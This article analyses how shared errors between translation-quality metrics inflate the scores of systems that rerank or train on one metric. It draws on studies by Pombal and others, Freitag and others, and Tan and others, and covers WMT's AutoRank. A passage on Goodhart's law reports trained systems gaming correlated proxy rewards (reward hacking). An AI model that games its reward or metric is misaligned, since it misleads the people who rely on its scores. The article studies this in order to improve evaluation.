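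Statisticians call p a partial correlation. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Partial correlation coefficient* defines it as the linear dependence between two variables after the influence of the others is removed.

Ordinary correlation can rank pairs of metrics in the wrong order of independence. Suppose two metrics correlate with each other at 0.64 and with quality at 0.8 each. Their partial correlation, controlling for quality, is zero, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A second pair of metrics correlate with each other at 0.30 and with quality at 0.3 each. Their partial correlation is (0.30 − 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.23. The second pair has more shared error, and its ordinary correlation is lower only because both metrics are noisier.

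Real metrics can be put through the same calculation. Pombal and colleagues compared nine metrics on the English to Chinese test set of WMT23, ranking the different translations of each source text and averaging the rank correlations over all the sources. COMET and BLEURT correlated at 0.75. If each of them correlated with human scores at 0.5, which is an illustrative figure, the partial correlation would be

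(0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.67

Most of the agreement between the two metrics would then have nothing to do with quality. This result depends less than one might expect on the correlation assumed between each metric and quality. If that correlation is 0.3, the partial correlation between the metrics is 0.73, and if it is 0.7, the partial correlation is still 0.51. Quality could explain all of the agreement only if both metrics correlated with it at 0.87, which would be very high for different translations of the same text. The best judge in the Amsterdam team's test reached only 0.31, though it did not have the reference translation that COMET and BLEURT use.

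The other correlations in the study suggest that the reference is a source of shared error. COMET correlated more strongly with the lexical metric chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56), which is from its own family. CometKiwi correlated most strongly with the QE version of MetricX (0.62), which comes from a different developer. A likely reason is that metrics which compare a translation with the same reference all misjudge it when the reference is odd or mistaken. If so, organisers who divided metrics by family could still have reference-based metrics on both sides, and those metrics would share the errors caused by the reference.

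### Keeping the best of twenty

A small model shows how much damage shared error can do. Let Q be the real quality of a candidate translation and S an error that two metrics share, such as the earlier bonus for formal wording. Each metric also has an error e of its own:

M₁ = Q + S + e₁
M₂ = Q + S + e₂
M₃ = Q + e₃

All these quantities are independent and normally distributed. Q has a variance of 1, while S and each e have a variance of 0.5. A team generates twenty candidates and keeps the one with the highest M₁ score.

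The variance of M₁ is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The best of twenty is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean (earlier given as nearly 1.9), according to the formula in John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). Selection therefore raises M₁ by 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64.

The rise in M₁ divides among its parts in proportion to their variances. Half of it, 1.32, is real quality (Q). A quarter, 0.66, is shared error (S), and the remaining 0.66 is error specific to M₁ (e₁). M₂ contains Q and S but not e₁, so it rises by 1.32 + 0.66 = 1.98. M₃ contains only Q, so it rises by 1.32.

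M₁ thus shows twice the real improvement. M₂ still overstates the improvement by half, even though the team never ran M₂. M₃ shows the improvement accurately.

Generating fewer candidates would shrink all the gains, but M₂ would still overstate the improvement by the same proportion. With eight candidates, for example, quality rises by 1.01 and M₂ by 1.51. Averaging M₂ with ten other metrics that contain S would not remove S either.

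This harms a ranking more than a general inflation of scores would, because teams use different metrics. Suppose Team A selects with M₁ and Team B with M₃, each from twenty candidates of the same average quality.

| Average gain from selection | Real quality | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, selecting with M₁ | 1.32 | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.32 |
| Team B, selecting with M₃ | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 2.29 |

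Team B has the better translations because it used M₃, the more accurate metric. But organisers who held out M₂ would rank Team A first by a wide margin, even if both teams had followed the rules. M₃ would rank the teams correctly but overstate Team B's lead, because Team B used it. Only a fourth metric that nobody had used and that was free of S would measure both gains correctly.

The model's M₁ and M₂ happen to correlate at 0.75, like COMET and BLEURT. Each correlates with quality at 0.71, so their partial correlation is 0.5. In general, for every standard deviation by which selection raises M₁, M₂ rises by r₁₂ standard deviations, of which only ab comes from quality. The difference, r₁₂ − ab, is the numerator of the partial correlation. It makes up a third of M₂'s gain in the model. For COMET and BLEURT, it would make up two thirds if each correlated with quality at the illustrative 0.5.

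These proportions also depend on how much the candidates differ. Twenty samples from one good translation model may be nearly equal in quality and still vary a lot in style. If the variance of Q falls to 0.25 while that of S stays at 0.5, M₂ overstates the improvement threefold. Correlations measured across the outputs of many systems, some good and some bad, will therefore tend to make a held-out metric look safer for judging rerankers than it is.

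### Errors that pull in opposite directions

Shared error can also be negative. A fourth metric, M₄ = Q − S + e₄, would penalise whatever M₁ and M₂ overrate. chrF may sometimes behave like this. A reranker that uses a learned metric may select a translation with freer wording, and its chrF score falls because fewer characters match the reference, whether or not the translation is any worse. Pombal and colleagues say in a footnote that lexical metrics may be biased against the interfering metric, and they leave it to future work to separate this bias from real differences.

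When the team selects with M₁, quality still rises by 1.32, but M₄ rises by only 0.66. If S had the same variance as Q, M₄ would not rise at all. A falling chrF score after optimisation on COMET is therefore, like a rising BLEURT score, weak evidence of how translation quality changed.

Organisers who picked the held-out metric with the lowest correlation with M₁ would choose a metric like M₄, which correlates with M₁ at only 0.25, over M₃, which correlates at 0.58. Yet M₃ is the independent one, while M₄ has a partial correlation with M₁ of −0.5. Averaging M₂ and M₄ gives the correct 1.32, but only because their biases are the same size in this model. Mixing learned and lexical metrics may not cancel their biases in practice.

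### Noisy human ratings

Nobody can observe Q, so in practice organisers would have to hold human ratings fixed instead, and individual ratings are unreliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the items. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated how well language models interpreted excerpts of text. Individual ratings had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, although the averaged ratings were acceptably reliable.

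The formula for the partial correlation can take this into account. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* quotes a version that includes the reliability of the control variable. With k for the reliability of the human ratings, it is

p = (r₁₂ − k·ab) / √((1 − k·a²)(1 − k·b²))

where a and b are still the correlations with real quality. Take the two metrics from earlier that correlate at 0.64 with each other and at 0.8 with quality, and have no shared error at all. With k = 0.5, the calculation gives 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47. Noise in the ratings alone would make two independent metrics look closely related. Averaging nine independent ratings of each translation would raise the reliability to 0.9, and the false partial correlation would fall to 0.15.

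*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* demonstrates the same error with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather but are otherwise unrelated. A spurious link between them remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations that controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the link, and *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that a larger sample only makes a spurious correlation easier to detect. Organisers therefore need more ratings of each translation as well as more translations.

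The estimate of shared error between COMET and BLEURT shrinks after correcting for noise in the ratings. If each metric has a correlation of 0.5 with ratings whose reliability is 0.5, its correlation with real quality is 0.71, and the partial correlation between the two metrics falls from 0.67 to 0.50. That is still a lot of shared error, but the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the ratings' reliability.

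Human ratings can also hide error that the metrics share, and correcting for random noise will not reveal it. If annotators give extra points for formal wording, metrics trained on their ratings will learn to do the same. The ratings then measure Q + S instead of Q, so holding them fixed removes S along with Q, and M₁ and M₂ appear perfectly independent. Adding annotators with the same bias would produce the same wrong result. Organisers would need annotators without this bias, for instance professional translators who mark specific errors instead of giving an overall impression.

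### When optimisation changes the relationship

So far, a team has picked among ordinary candidates, and each metric's relation to quality has stayed the same. Stronger optimisation can change that relation. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

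The model above shows the regressional variant. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable. This variant is the mildest because the exaggeration is predictable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that Bayesian reasoning is enough to deal with it. An organiser who knew the variances in the model could correct for it by multiplying M₂'s gain by two thirds.

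In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between metric and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. A learned metric has a comparable range, set by the human-rated translations it was trained on. A system trained for thousands of steps to raise its score on the metric can produce translations outside that range, where developers have no human ratings to check the metric against.

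Even ordinary reranking can leave the range if there are enough candidates. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is nonsense that the metric happens to score above every real translation. Among 20 candidates, such nonsense appears 2% of the time. Among 5,000, it appears more than 99% of the time, and the system submits it. In the normal model, more candidates always improve quality a little. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. In what they call the weak form of the law, too much optimisation is useless, while in the strong form, which long-tailed errors make possible, it is harmful. A correlation gives little information about such rare cases, so two metrics could have a partial correlation near zero on typical translations and still give top scores to the same nonsense.

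The causal variant arises when someone changes a feature that used to accompany quality but doesn't change the quality itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a learned scorer may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. If two scorers had learned to reward length, both scores would rise.

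A low correlation between two metrics among heavily optimised systems does not prove that the metrics are independent. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two correlated school tests. If a teacher coaches students in test-taking, a skill that helps with both, the correlation will probably fall, because the skill then accounts for less of the difference between students. The same could happen to metrics. If every team in a competition had pushed S to the same high level, M₁ and M₂ would correlate across their systems at 0.67 instead of 0.75, and their partial correlation would be zero. Every score would still contain the same inflation, so the ranking would be fair, but comparing the scores with an earlier year's would suggest progress that had not taken place.

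In the adversarial variant, teams choose their own metric knowing which one the organisers will use. For instance, if the lists of permitted and held-out metrics are published, a team can rerank with the permitted metric closest to a held-out one. The closest pair of metrics across the two lists therefore matters more to organisers than the typical pair.

Experiments in reinforcement learning confirm that two correlated metrics may not stay correlated once a system is trained to maximise one of them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) covers four tasks: controlling traffic, managing a pandemic, regulating blood glucose and training a language model on human feedback. In the traffic task, the goal was to shorten commutes, and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated under ordinary driving. When the researchers trained a system to maximise average speed, the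 correlation broke down, and the system did worse on commute times than the ordinary driving they had started from. The same happened in the other three tasks.

Systems can game a stand-in metric even when it remains correlated with the goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the correlation was lower for fully trained systems than for early ones but stayed high in most of the environments tested, and systems still gamed the stand-in. Because many different stand-ins can have the same correlation with the goal, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train their systems to do well under the worst of them. Organisers who know only how their metrics correlate on ordinary systems would also have to plan for the worst case.

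### How organisers could test for independence

Metric scores alone cannot show whether two metrics are independent. Suppose that Q had a variance of 1.5 in the model and that there were no shared error. M₁ and M₂ would still have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.75, and keeping the best of twenty by M₁ would still raise them by 2.64 and 1.98. All the scores that organisers could compute would look the same as before, but the real improvement would be 1.98 instead of 1.32, exactly matching the gain in M₂. Adding M₃ would help organisers tell the two cases apart only if they already knew that M₃ was free of shared error, which is what they were trying to find out.

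Researchers can tell the two cases apart using human ratings, but only if these include ratings of optimised translations. Ratings of ordinary systems would be enough to estimate a partial correlation, but the extremal and causal variants appear only after optimisation. Pombal and colleagues write that banning the evaluation metrics during training will not be enough unless researchers understand how metrics are related. They say the main missing resource is datasets with both metric interference and human judgements.

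A direct test would start with one translation system and produce several versions of its output, one without any selection and one reranked with each development metric. Annotators would rate every version without knowing which one they were reading. The organisers would also measure how much each held-out metric normally rises per point of human-rated quality, using an improvement made without any metric, such as replacing a small system with a larger one. If a held-out metric rises faster than that under reranking with a development metric, the two share error. In the model, M₂ normally rises by one point per point of quality, but by one and a half under selection with M₁. M₃ rises by one point in both cases.

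The ratings would be expensive. The Hunyuan team's annotators differed by a standard deviation of nearly 16 points. If one annotator rates the plain version of a passage and another rates the reranked version, their disagreement alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 22 points. To measure the average difference with a standard error of one point, organisers would need about 485 passages, and that many again for each further development metric and each language pair. But testing more held-out metrics costs almost nothing, because organisers can run them on translations that people have already rated.

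Calculating partial correlations from the systems in a past competition would be less expensive, but the results would rarely mean much. With twenty systems, even two independent metrics could easily show a partial correlation anywhere between −0.45 and 0.45. Teams that rerank also differ from those that don't in their models, data and budgets, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in scores to the metric.

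The competition could supply better data if each team that reranks also submitted its translations from before reranking. A team that trains with a metric as its reward could likewise submit output from the last version of its model saved before that training. WMT already plans to have people evaluate nearly every system, so the main extra work would be a second set of ratings for each of these teams. The results would also apply to optimisation as strong as teams use in practice, unlike those of a laboratory test with twenty candidates.

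## What happens to the scores of a metric that nobody optimised?

For years, researchers have run parts of this test by optimising a system with one metric, scoring it with others and sometimes asking people to rate the result. In 2010, Daniel Cer, Christopher Manning and Dan Jurafsky tuned a statistical translation system to one lexical metric at a time, including BLEU, NIST, METEOR and TER, and scored each version with the rest. Tuning to a metric was generally the best way to do well on it. But people tended to prefer the versions tuned to BLEU or NIST over the one tuned to TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. TER correlated well with human judgement, so a metric can be good at scoring ordinary systems and still be a poor target for tuning.

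Pombal and colleagues trace the problem back further, to a 2006 paper by Chris Callison-Burch and others, which showed that optimising BLEU does not necessarily make translations better in the judgement of human readers, partly because BLEU gives no credit for synonyms. Pombal and colleagues repeated the test with several learned metrics that do give credit for synonyms.

### Training data chosen by a metric

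Their filtering experiment used the three barely overlapping selections of training data described earlier, made with CometKiwi and the QE versions of xCOMET and MetricX. They trained a separate copy of Gemma-2B, a small general-purpose language model from Google, on each selection and on a random sample of the same size. They then scored the four models on the WMT23 test set with nine metrics.

In English-to-Chinese translation, each filtered model scored highest on the metric used to select its training data. On xCOMET, for example, the model trained on xCOMET's selection scored 74.75, compared with 73.81 for MetricX's selection and 73.23 for CometKiwi's. The reference-based versions of xCOMET and MetricX were not used for filtering, but the same models scored highest on them as on the QE versions. If organisers had held out the reference-based xCOMET, a team that filtered with the QE version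 would have won.

Pombal and colleagues write that their conclusions also hold for the other three directions they tested, but their figures mostly contradict this one. The model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored best on the QE versions of all three metrics for English to German, German to English and Chinese to English. For German to English, the models trained on the xCOMET and MetricX selections did worse than the model trained on a random sample, even on the metrics used to select their data. MetricX's error estimate was 5.94 for the random-sample model and 7.34 for the model trained on MetricX's selection.

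CometKiwi filtering beat the random sample on all nine metrics in all four directions. These 36 results are not independent, since BLEU and chrF scores, for instance, correlate at 0.94. But the improvement is probably real, because an error that the learned metrics share with CometKiwi seems unlikely to raise the lexical scores too. Nobody rated these models' translations by hand.

Filtering can still mislead a team that checks only one metric. In English-to-German translation, filtering with xCOMET raised the xCOMET score from 61.23 to 63.00, while COMET fell from 69.34 to 65.46 and chrF from 50.75 to 39.61. BLEURT, which wasn't used for filtering, also rose slightly, from 53.61 to 53.97, so a team that checked only BLEURT would have kept the bad data.

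Reinforcement learning, which Pombal and colleagues did not test, can produce a similar split between metrics. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, reproduced a method that trains Qwen2.5 models with CometKiwi-XL as the reward. From English to Chinese, the trained 7B model scored 78.01 on xCOMET, against 73.62 for the ordinary 7B model. MetricX and Remedy, a newer learned metric, also improved, but BLEU fell from 35.2 to 27.8. For the 3B model, BLEU fell by a similar amount, and xCOMET and Remedy also fell. The two results suggest that gains from the same reward can carry over to learned metrics not used in training for one model but not for another. This study also had no human ratings.

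### Selecting translations with COMET

In their second experiment, Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates per source text from Tower-v2-7B, Unbabel's translation model. They chose one by MBR decoding with COMET, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU as the utility function. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable next word at each step without using any metric.

From English to Chinese, selecting with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38. The score on xCOMET, which was not used for selection, also rose, from 87.27 to 87.95, but BLEURT fell from 72.89 to 72.55 and chrF from 43.23 to 39.75. Organisers would have seen an improvement if they had held out xCOMET, a slight decline if they had held out BLEURT, and a steep decline if they had held out chrF.

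Selection raised COMET by 1.16, much more than the 0.10 gained by replacing the 7B model with the 70B version under greedy decoding. People would prefer the selected translations more than 90% of the time, according to the estimate in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*. Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high, because the estimate assumes that COMET did not influence the output.

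The following table shows how scores change from greedy decoding when COMET is used to select the output. MetricX estimates errors, so a negative change in its score is an improvement.

| Direction | COMET | xCOMET | MetricX | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | +1.16 | +0.68 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −3.48 |
| English to German | +1.31 | +1.07 | −0.22 | +0.99 | −1.25 |
| German to English | +0.74 | +0.53 | −0.17 | +0.25 | −1.15 |
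| Chinese to English | +0.74 | +0.31 | −0.11 | +0.15 | −0.93 |

BLEURT fell only in English-to-Chinese translation, and that fall isn't robust, because BLEURT stayed within 0.01 points of its greedy score with 50 candidates or with the 70B model. Usually, all the learned metrics improve and the lexical ones get worse.

A metric's score rises much more when that metric is used for selection than when another metric is. From English to German, COMET rose by 1.31 points when selection used COMET and by 0.30 when it used BLEURT. Evaluating with a metric that wasn't used for selection therefore removes some of the inflation, but we can't tell from these scores alone whether it removes all of it.

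Selecting from the same 20 candidates with chrF instead of COMET gave a chrF score of 43.45, slightly above greedy decoding. Sampling alone therefore does not explain the drop in chrF, even though sampled translations tend to contain more unusual wording than greedy ones. The samples included plenty of translations close to the reference, and selecting with COMET discarded many of them.

Pombal and colleagues also tried two language models trained as judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on translation from Chinese to English. Selecting translations with Prometheus raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 on a five-point scale and improved InstructScore very slightly, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with InstructScore also raised Prometheus slightly and lowered COMET. Selecting with COMET raised both judges' scores. Reranking with one of these judges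 would therefore improve a team's result if the organisers held out the other judge, but worsen it if they held out COMET.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Pombal and colleagues compared the COMET-selected translations with the greedy ones passage by passage, because system averages don't show whether COMET and chrF disagree a little on every translation or a lot on a few. The two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63% of passages. For roughly a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. In the comparison between the 70B and 7B models, where no metric had selected the output, the two agreed on more than 70% of passages.

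Among passages where selection left chrF unchanged, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to distortion caused by selection, because they saw no such rise when they compared the two model sizes. But the larger model scored only 0.10 points higher on COMET and 0.43 higher on chrF, so there was little improvement that could have produced a rise. A real improvement that chrF can't detect, such as a more natural synonym, would also raise COMET without changing chrF.

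Selecting with BLEURT shifted COMET relative to chrF in the same way, but by less. This is the paper's main evidence that the distortion spreads to metrics nobody optimised, and it has the same weakness, because the shift is measured only against chrF.

Human scores provide a better standard. Pombal and colleagues took two systems from the English-to-Chinese task at WMT24: GPT-4, which people had rated best, and Tower-v2-70B with COMET-based MBR decoding. They compared each with four other systems that had certainly not used COMET. For a given difference in human scores, COMET gave Tower a bigger advantage than it gave GPT-4. This is evidence that selection inflated Tower's score, though COMET might also underrate GPT-4's style for unrelated reasons. Human ratings of Tower's greedy translations would have separated the two explanations. The comparison used only COMET, the metric used for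 selection, so it does not show how far an unused metric departs from human judgement.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) selected translations with a range of metrics, scored each set with all the others, and collected human ratings for six of their fourteen language pairs. Learned metrics overestimated the quality of MBR output compared with the human ratings, even when a different learned metric had made the selection. This is more direct evidence that the metrics share errors than the automatic scores alone can provide.

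Kovacs and colleagues also found that people rated translations chosen using several metrics together higher than those chosen using a single metric. But using several metrics for selection, like combining rewards in training, leaves organisers with fewer unused metrics for the evaluation.

### Ranking a system that used COMET

An inflated score matters most to organisers if it changes the ranking. Unbabel entered Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR decoding at WMT24. Pombal and colleagues tested how accurately various metrics ranked it against each rival in 11 translation directions.

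They used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which takes into account how clear a difference is as well as its direction. For each pair of systems, one statistical test uses the human scores and another uses the metric's scores. SPA is the average over pairs of

1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|

where pʰ and pᵐ are the p-values from the human and metric tests of whether the first system is better. If people clearly prefer the first system (pʰ = 0.01) and the metric agrees (pᵐ = 0.03), the pair contributes 0.98. If the metric strongly favours the other system (pᵐ = 0.99), the pair contributes 0.02. A metric that always returned 0.5 would score at least 0.5 overall.

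COMET, which was used to select Tower's output, scored 0.8277. The learned metrics not used for selection scored slightly lower, with 0.8219 for CometKiwi and MetricX and 0.8199 for xCOMET. chrF scored only 0.5958. Some of the individual directions help explain these averages.

| Direction | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.307 |
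| English to Chinese | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.543 |
| English to Icelandic | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| English to Japanese | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.766 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 0.900 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.813 | 0.911 |

In several directions the four learned metrics have exactly the same SPA, probably because they all rank Tower above every rival with near certainty. Their p-values would then be practically identical, and SPA would depend only on the human scores. Human raters agreed that Tower was better than nearly all its rivals in Czech, but much less often in Japanese. Pombal and colleagues report that Tower came first in every direction on the task's automatic metrics but not in the human evaluation.

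COMET's small lead over the others depends on the Czech to Ukrainian results, so it does not show that the optimised metric is the best judge. Without those results, COMET's average is 0.820, and the other three score between 0.822 and 0.824. Against Tower's three strongest rivals, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, COMET leads CometKiwi and xCOMET by 0.32 in Czech to Ukrainian, about what one comparison out of three would contribute. COMET apparently ranked one of these rivals above Tower, as the human raters did, while the other learned metrics did not.

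All the metrics also performed worst on comparisons with those three rivals, which are the comparisons a competition depends on to pick a winner. COMET averaged 0.68 on them over the 11 directions, the other learned metrics about 0.65 and chrF 0.46.

Dropping COMET from the evaluation would therefore have changed almost nothing. If organisers had replaced it with xCOMET or MetricX, Tower would still have come first with the same translations, and readers might have trusted the ranking more because Unbabel had not used those metrics to select translations. chrF would have given a different ranking, but a less accurate one overall. It beat all four learned metrics in four of the 11 directions, including English to Japanese and English to Icelandic, but did badly in most of the others, and organisers could not have known in advance where it would do well.

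A ban on COMET would have forced Unbabel to select differently. But a team barred from one learned metric could get much the same benefit on a held-out metric by using another. In the English to Chinese experiment, selecting with BLEURT improved MetricX from 1.40 to 1.29, slightly more than selecting with COMET did.

This tests a single optimised system, and the other metrics were unused only in that they did not select its output. Pombal and colleagues also cite Tower-v2 as a model whose developers used metrics to filter its training data. The result might differ in a shared task where many teams reranked their outputs, each with a different metric.

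### What a rise in an unused metric means

Human ratings of the selected translations are needed to separate real improvement from shared error. Google researchers collected such ratings in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021), one of the earliest studies of MBR decoding with learned metrics. They sampled 1,000 candidates per sentence and compared MBR decoding with beam search, a standard method that looks for the most probable translation.

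Selecting with BLEURT v0.2 clearly improved the English-to-German translations. Professional translators marked every error, counting 5 points for a major one and usually 1 for a minor one. The average penalty fell from 2.030 to 1.661 points per sentence. Major errors from inappropriate terminology, for example, fell from 151 to 98.

BLEURT nevertheless overstated the improvement. It scored beam search at 71.6, a human translation at 75.6 and the selected translations at 79.0. But the human translation had only 0.388 error points, so selection had closed just 22% of the gap in error points between beam search and the human translation. The two scales need not be proportional, but rescaling cannot reconcile them because they rank the selected and human translations in opposite orders.

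Freitag and colleagues had selected the translations with BLEURT, so some exaggeration in its scores was to be expected. They also scored the translations with two QE metrics from the COMET family, and tried selecting with each of those instead. Professional translators rated the results from 0 to 6.

| English to German output | BLEU | COMET-QE-20 | COMET-QE-21 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
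| Beam search | 34.3 | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE-20 | 20.1 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE-21 | 15.2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

Selecting translations with BLEURT raised the COMET-QE-20 score from 36.0 to 43.4, and selecting them with COMET-QE-21 raised it to 43.5. Neither selection used COMET-QE-20. People judged the translations selected with BLEURT to be better than beam search output, and those selected with COMET-QE-21 to be much worse. If organisers had held out COMET-QE-20, they could not have distinguished the two systems by its scores.

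The reranked translations were sometimes unrelated to the source sentence. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding avoids many of these because an unrelated candidate has little in common with the others, while a QE metric scores each candidate alone. The results also depend on the translation model. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the BLEURT experiment with a model about a quarter of the size, BLEURT still rose, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55.

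These experiments used older metrics and translation models. Tan and colleagues found that QE reranking could work much better with newer ones. They generated up to 1,024 translations of each text with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, selected one with CometKiwi and scored it with other metrics. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators also rated translations of 50 passages for each model. With reranking, the average rating rose from 44.66 to 67.42 out of 100 for the 7B model, and from 69.42 to 74.58 for the 72B model. Ratings rose for all five models, as did scores on the learned metrics that weren't used for selection, so in this case the higher metric scores reflected better translations.

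The ratings are less reliable on the size of the improvement. Before selection, the 3B model scored slightly higher than the 7B one, which suggests the ratings are fairly noisy. The selected 3B translations beat those of the 7B and 14B models but not the 32B or 72B, although Tan and colleagues write that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently outperformed larger ones with a single candidate.

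The gains also seem to have become less genuine as the number of candidates grew. For the 7B model translating from English to Chinese, going from one candidate to eight raised xCOMET by 3.38 points and Remedy by 2.01. Going from eight to 1,024 raised xCOMET by another 2.12 but Remedy by only 0.41. If both metrics had kept the same relationship with CometKiwi, as in the simple model of the previous section, their later gains would have shrunk in the same proportion. xCOMET comes from the same developers as CometKiwi, so its scores may have kept rising partly because the two metrics share errors. Remedy may also be less sensitive to differences between good translations.

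A higher score on a learned metric that was not optimised is therefore reasonable evidence of improvement when the system already translates well and the metric comes from a different family than the optimised one. It does not reliably show how much the system has improved, or whether it is now better than a rival that selected its output differently.

### What a fall in a lexical metric means

Selecting translations with a learned metric usually lowers BLEU or chrF, and this drop is just as ambiguous. When Freitag and colleagues selected with BLEURT, BLEU fell by 8.9 points for their larger model and by 10.4 for the smaller one. People preferred the selected translations from the larger model, but the beam search translations from the smaller one.

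A much better translation can score lower on BLEU if its wording is freer. Freitag and colleagues had two human translations of the same German test set. With one as the reference, the other scored 31.5 on BLEU and beam search output scored 34.3, although the human translation had about a fifth as many error points as the beam search output. Beam search tends to choose common, literal wording, which is more likely to match a reference. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that some small models caught up with larger ones in human ratings, but none did on BLEU or chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words), however many candidates they generated.

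But Tan and colleagues also reported a case where the lexical metrics were right and all the learned ones were wrong. Qwen2.5 translates poorly into Icelandic, and its translations sometimes switch into Chinese. As the number of candidates increased, CometKiwi selected more of these mixed translations. For one sentence about prison oversight, the candidate it scored highest out of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese. That candidate scored 0.80, compared with 0.30 for a single sample in garbled Icelandic. The Chinese text conveys the English source fairly well, so CometKiwi apparently measured whether the meaning matched but not whether the translation was in the right language.

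Scores on the unused learned metrics also rose steadily, even though those metrics compare the output with an Icelandic reference. These metrics came from three different developers, so holding out a whole family would not have helped. BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest, because Chinese characters match nothing in an Icelandic reference.

Organisers could therefore use a lexical metric as a warning without letting it decide the ranking. If a system does well on the learned metrics but its chrF score is far below those of similar systems, someone who knows the language should read a sample of its translations. A few dozen passages would be enough to notice that a system was answering in Chinese, but not to tell which of two good systems was better.

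## What happened when the WMT translation task changed its automatic metrics?

WMT has changed how it uses automatic metrics twice since 2024, both times after an optimised system had done much better on its metrics than with human annotators. The changes amount to a field test of held-out metrics, with far more systems than a laboratory experiment. But the teams, languages and texts also changed every year, so it is harder to tell what caused a result.

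In 2024 the organisers combined MetricX and CometKiwi into one automatic score, AutoRank. Tower-v2, whose output was selected using COMET, came first on AutoRank in every language pair, but not in every pair in the human evaluation. AutoRank did not include COMET, but its two metrics ranked Tower-v2 much as COMET did.

For 2025 the organisers added LLM judges, which they hoped would be less biased towards systems that had used a trained metric to rerank their output.

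### How AutoRank worked in 2025

According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, AutoRank averaged five scores for most language pairs. Three came from trained metrics. MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and xCOMET-XL compared the translation with a human reference, while CometKiwi-XL used no reference. The other two scores came from GEMBA-ESA, run once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and once with Cohere's Command A. GEMBA-ESA is a published prompt that asks a language model to score a translation as human annotators do under Error Span Annotation (ESA). They mark each error as minor or major, then give the translation a score from 0 to 100. The prompt names the target language because metrics that use no reference can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language.

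The organisers made two exceptions. Where no human reference existed, they dropped CometKiwi because MetricX and xCOMET already supplied reference-free scores. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the least data, they used only chrF++ because nobody had established that the other metrics worked for those languages.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Average each metric's scores over all the passages, which gives each system one score x per metric.
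2. Put the metrics on a common scale with z = (x − median) / (highest − 25th percentile), where the median, the highest score and the 25th percentile are those of all the systems in that language pair.
3. Average the z values with equal weights.
4. Stretch the averages along a line so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems.

The second step stops a single terrible system from compressing the other systems' scores into a narrow range, as it would if the organisers divided by the full range. It also limits what a team can gain by inflating one metric, since the top system's z can never exceed 1. But a team that inflates three metrics at once gains on all three, and three of the five were trained metrics. The organisers acknowledged that the scores of trained metrics often correlate highly with one another.

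For example, in English to Egyptian Arabic translation, Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had the best AutoRank of 37 systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the organisers ran with an ordinary prompt, came eighth. In the following table, the number after each arrow is z. MetricX counts errors, so the organisers negated its scores so that higher is better.

| Metric | Median | Highest minus 25th percentile | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
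|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.552 | 0.132 | 0.658 → 0.80 | 0.552 → 0.00 |
| MetricX-24 | −8.5 | 4.2 | −5.7 → 0.67 | −7.6 → 0.21 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.247 | 0.168 | 0.388 → 0.84 | 0.267 → 0.12 |
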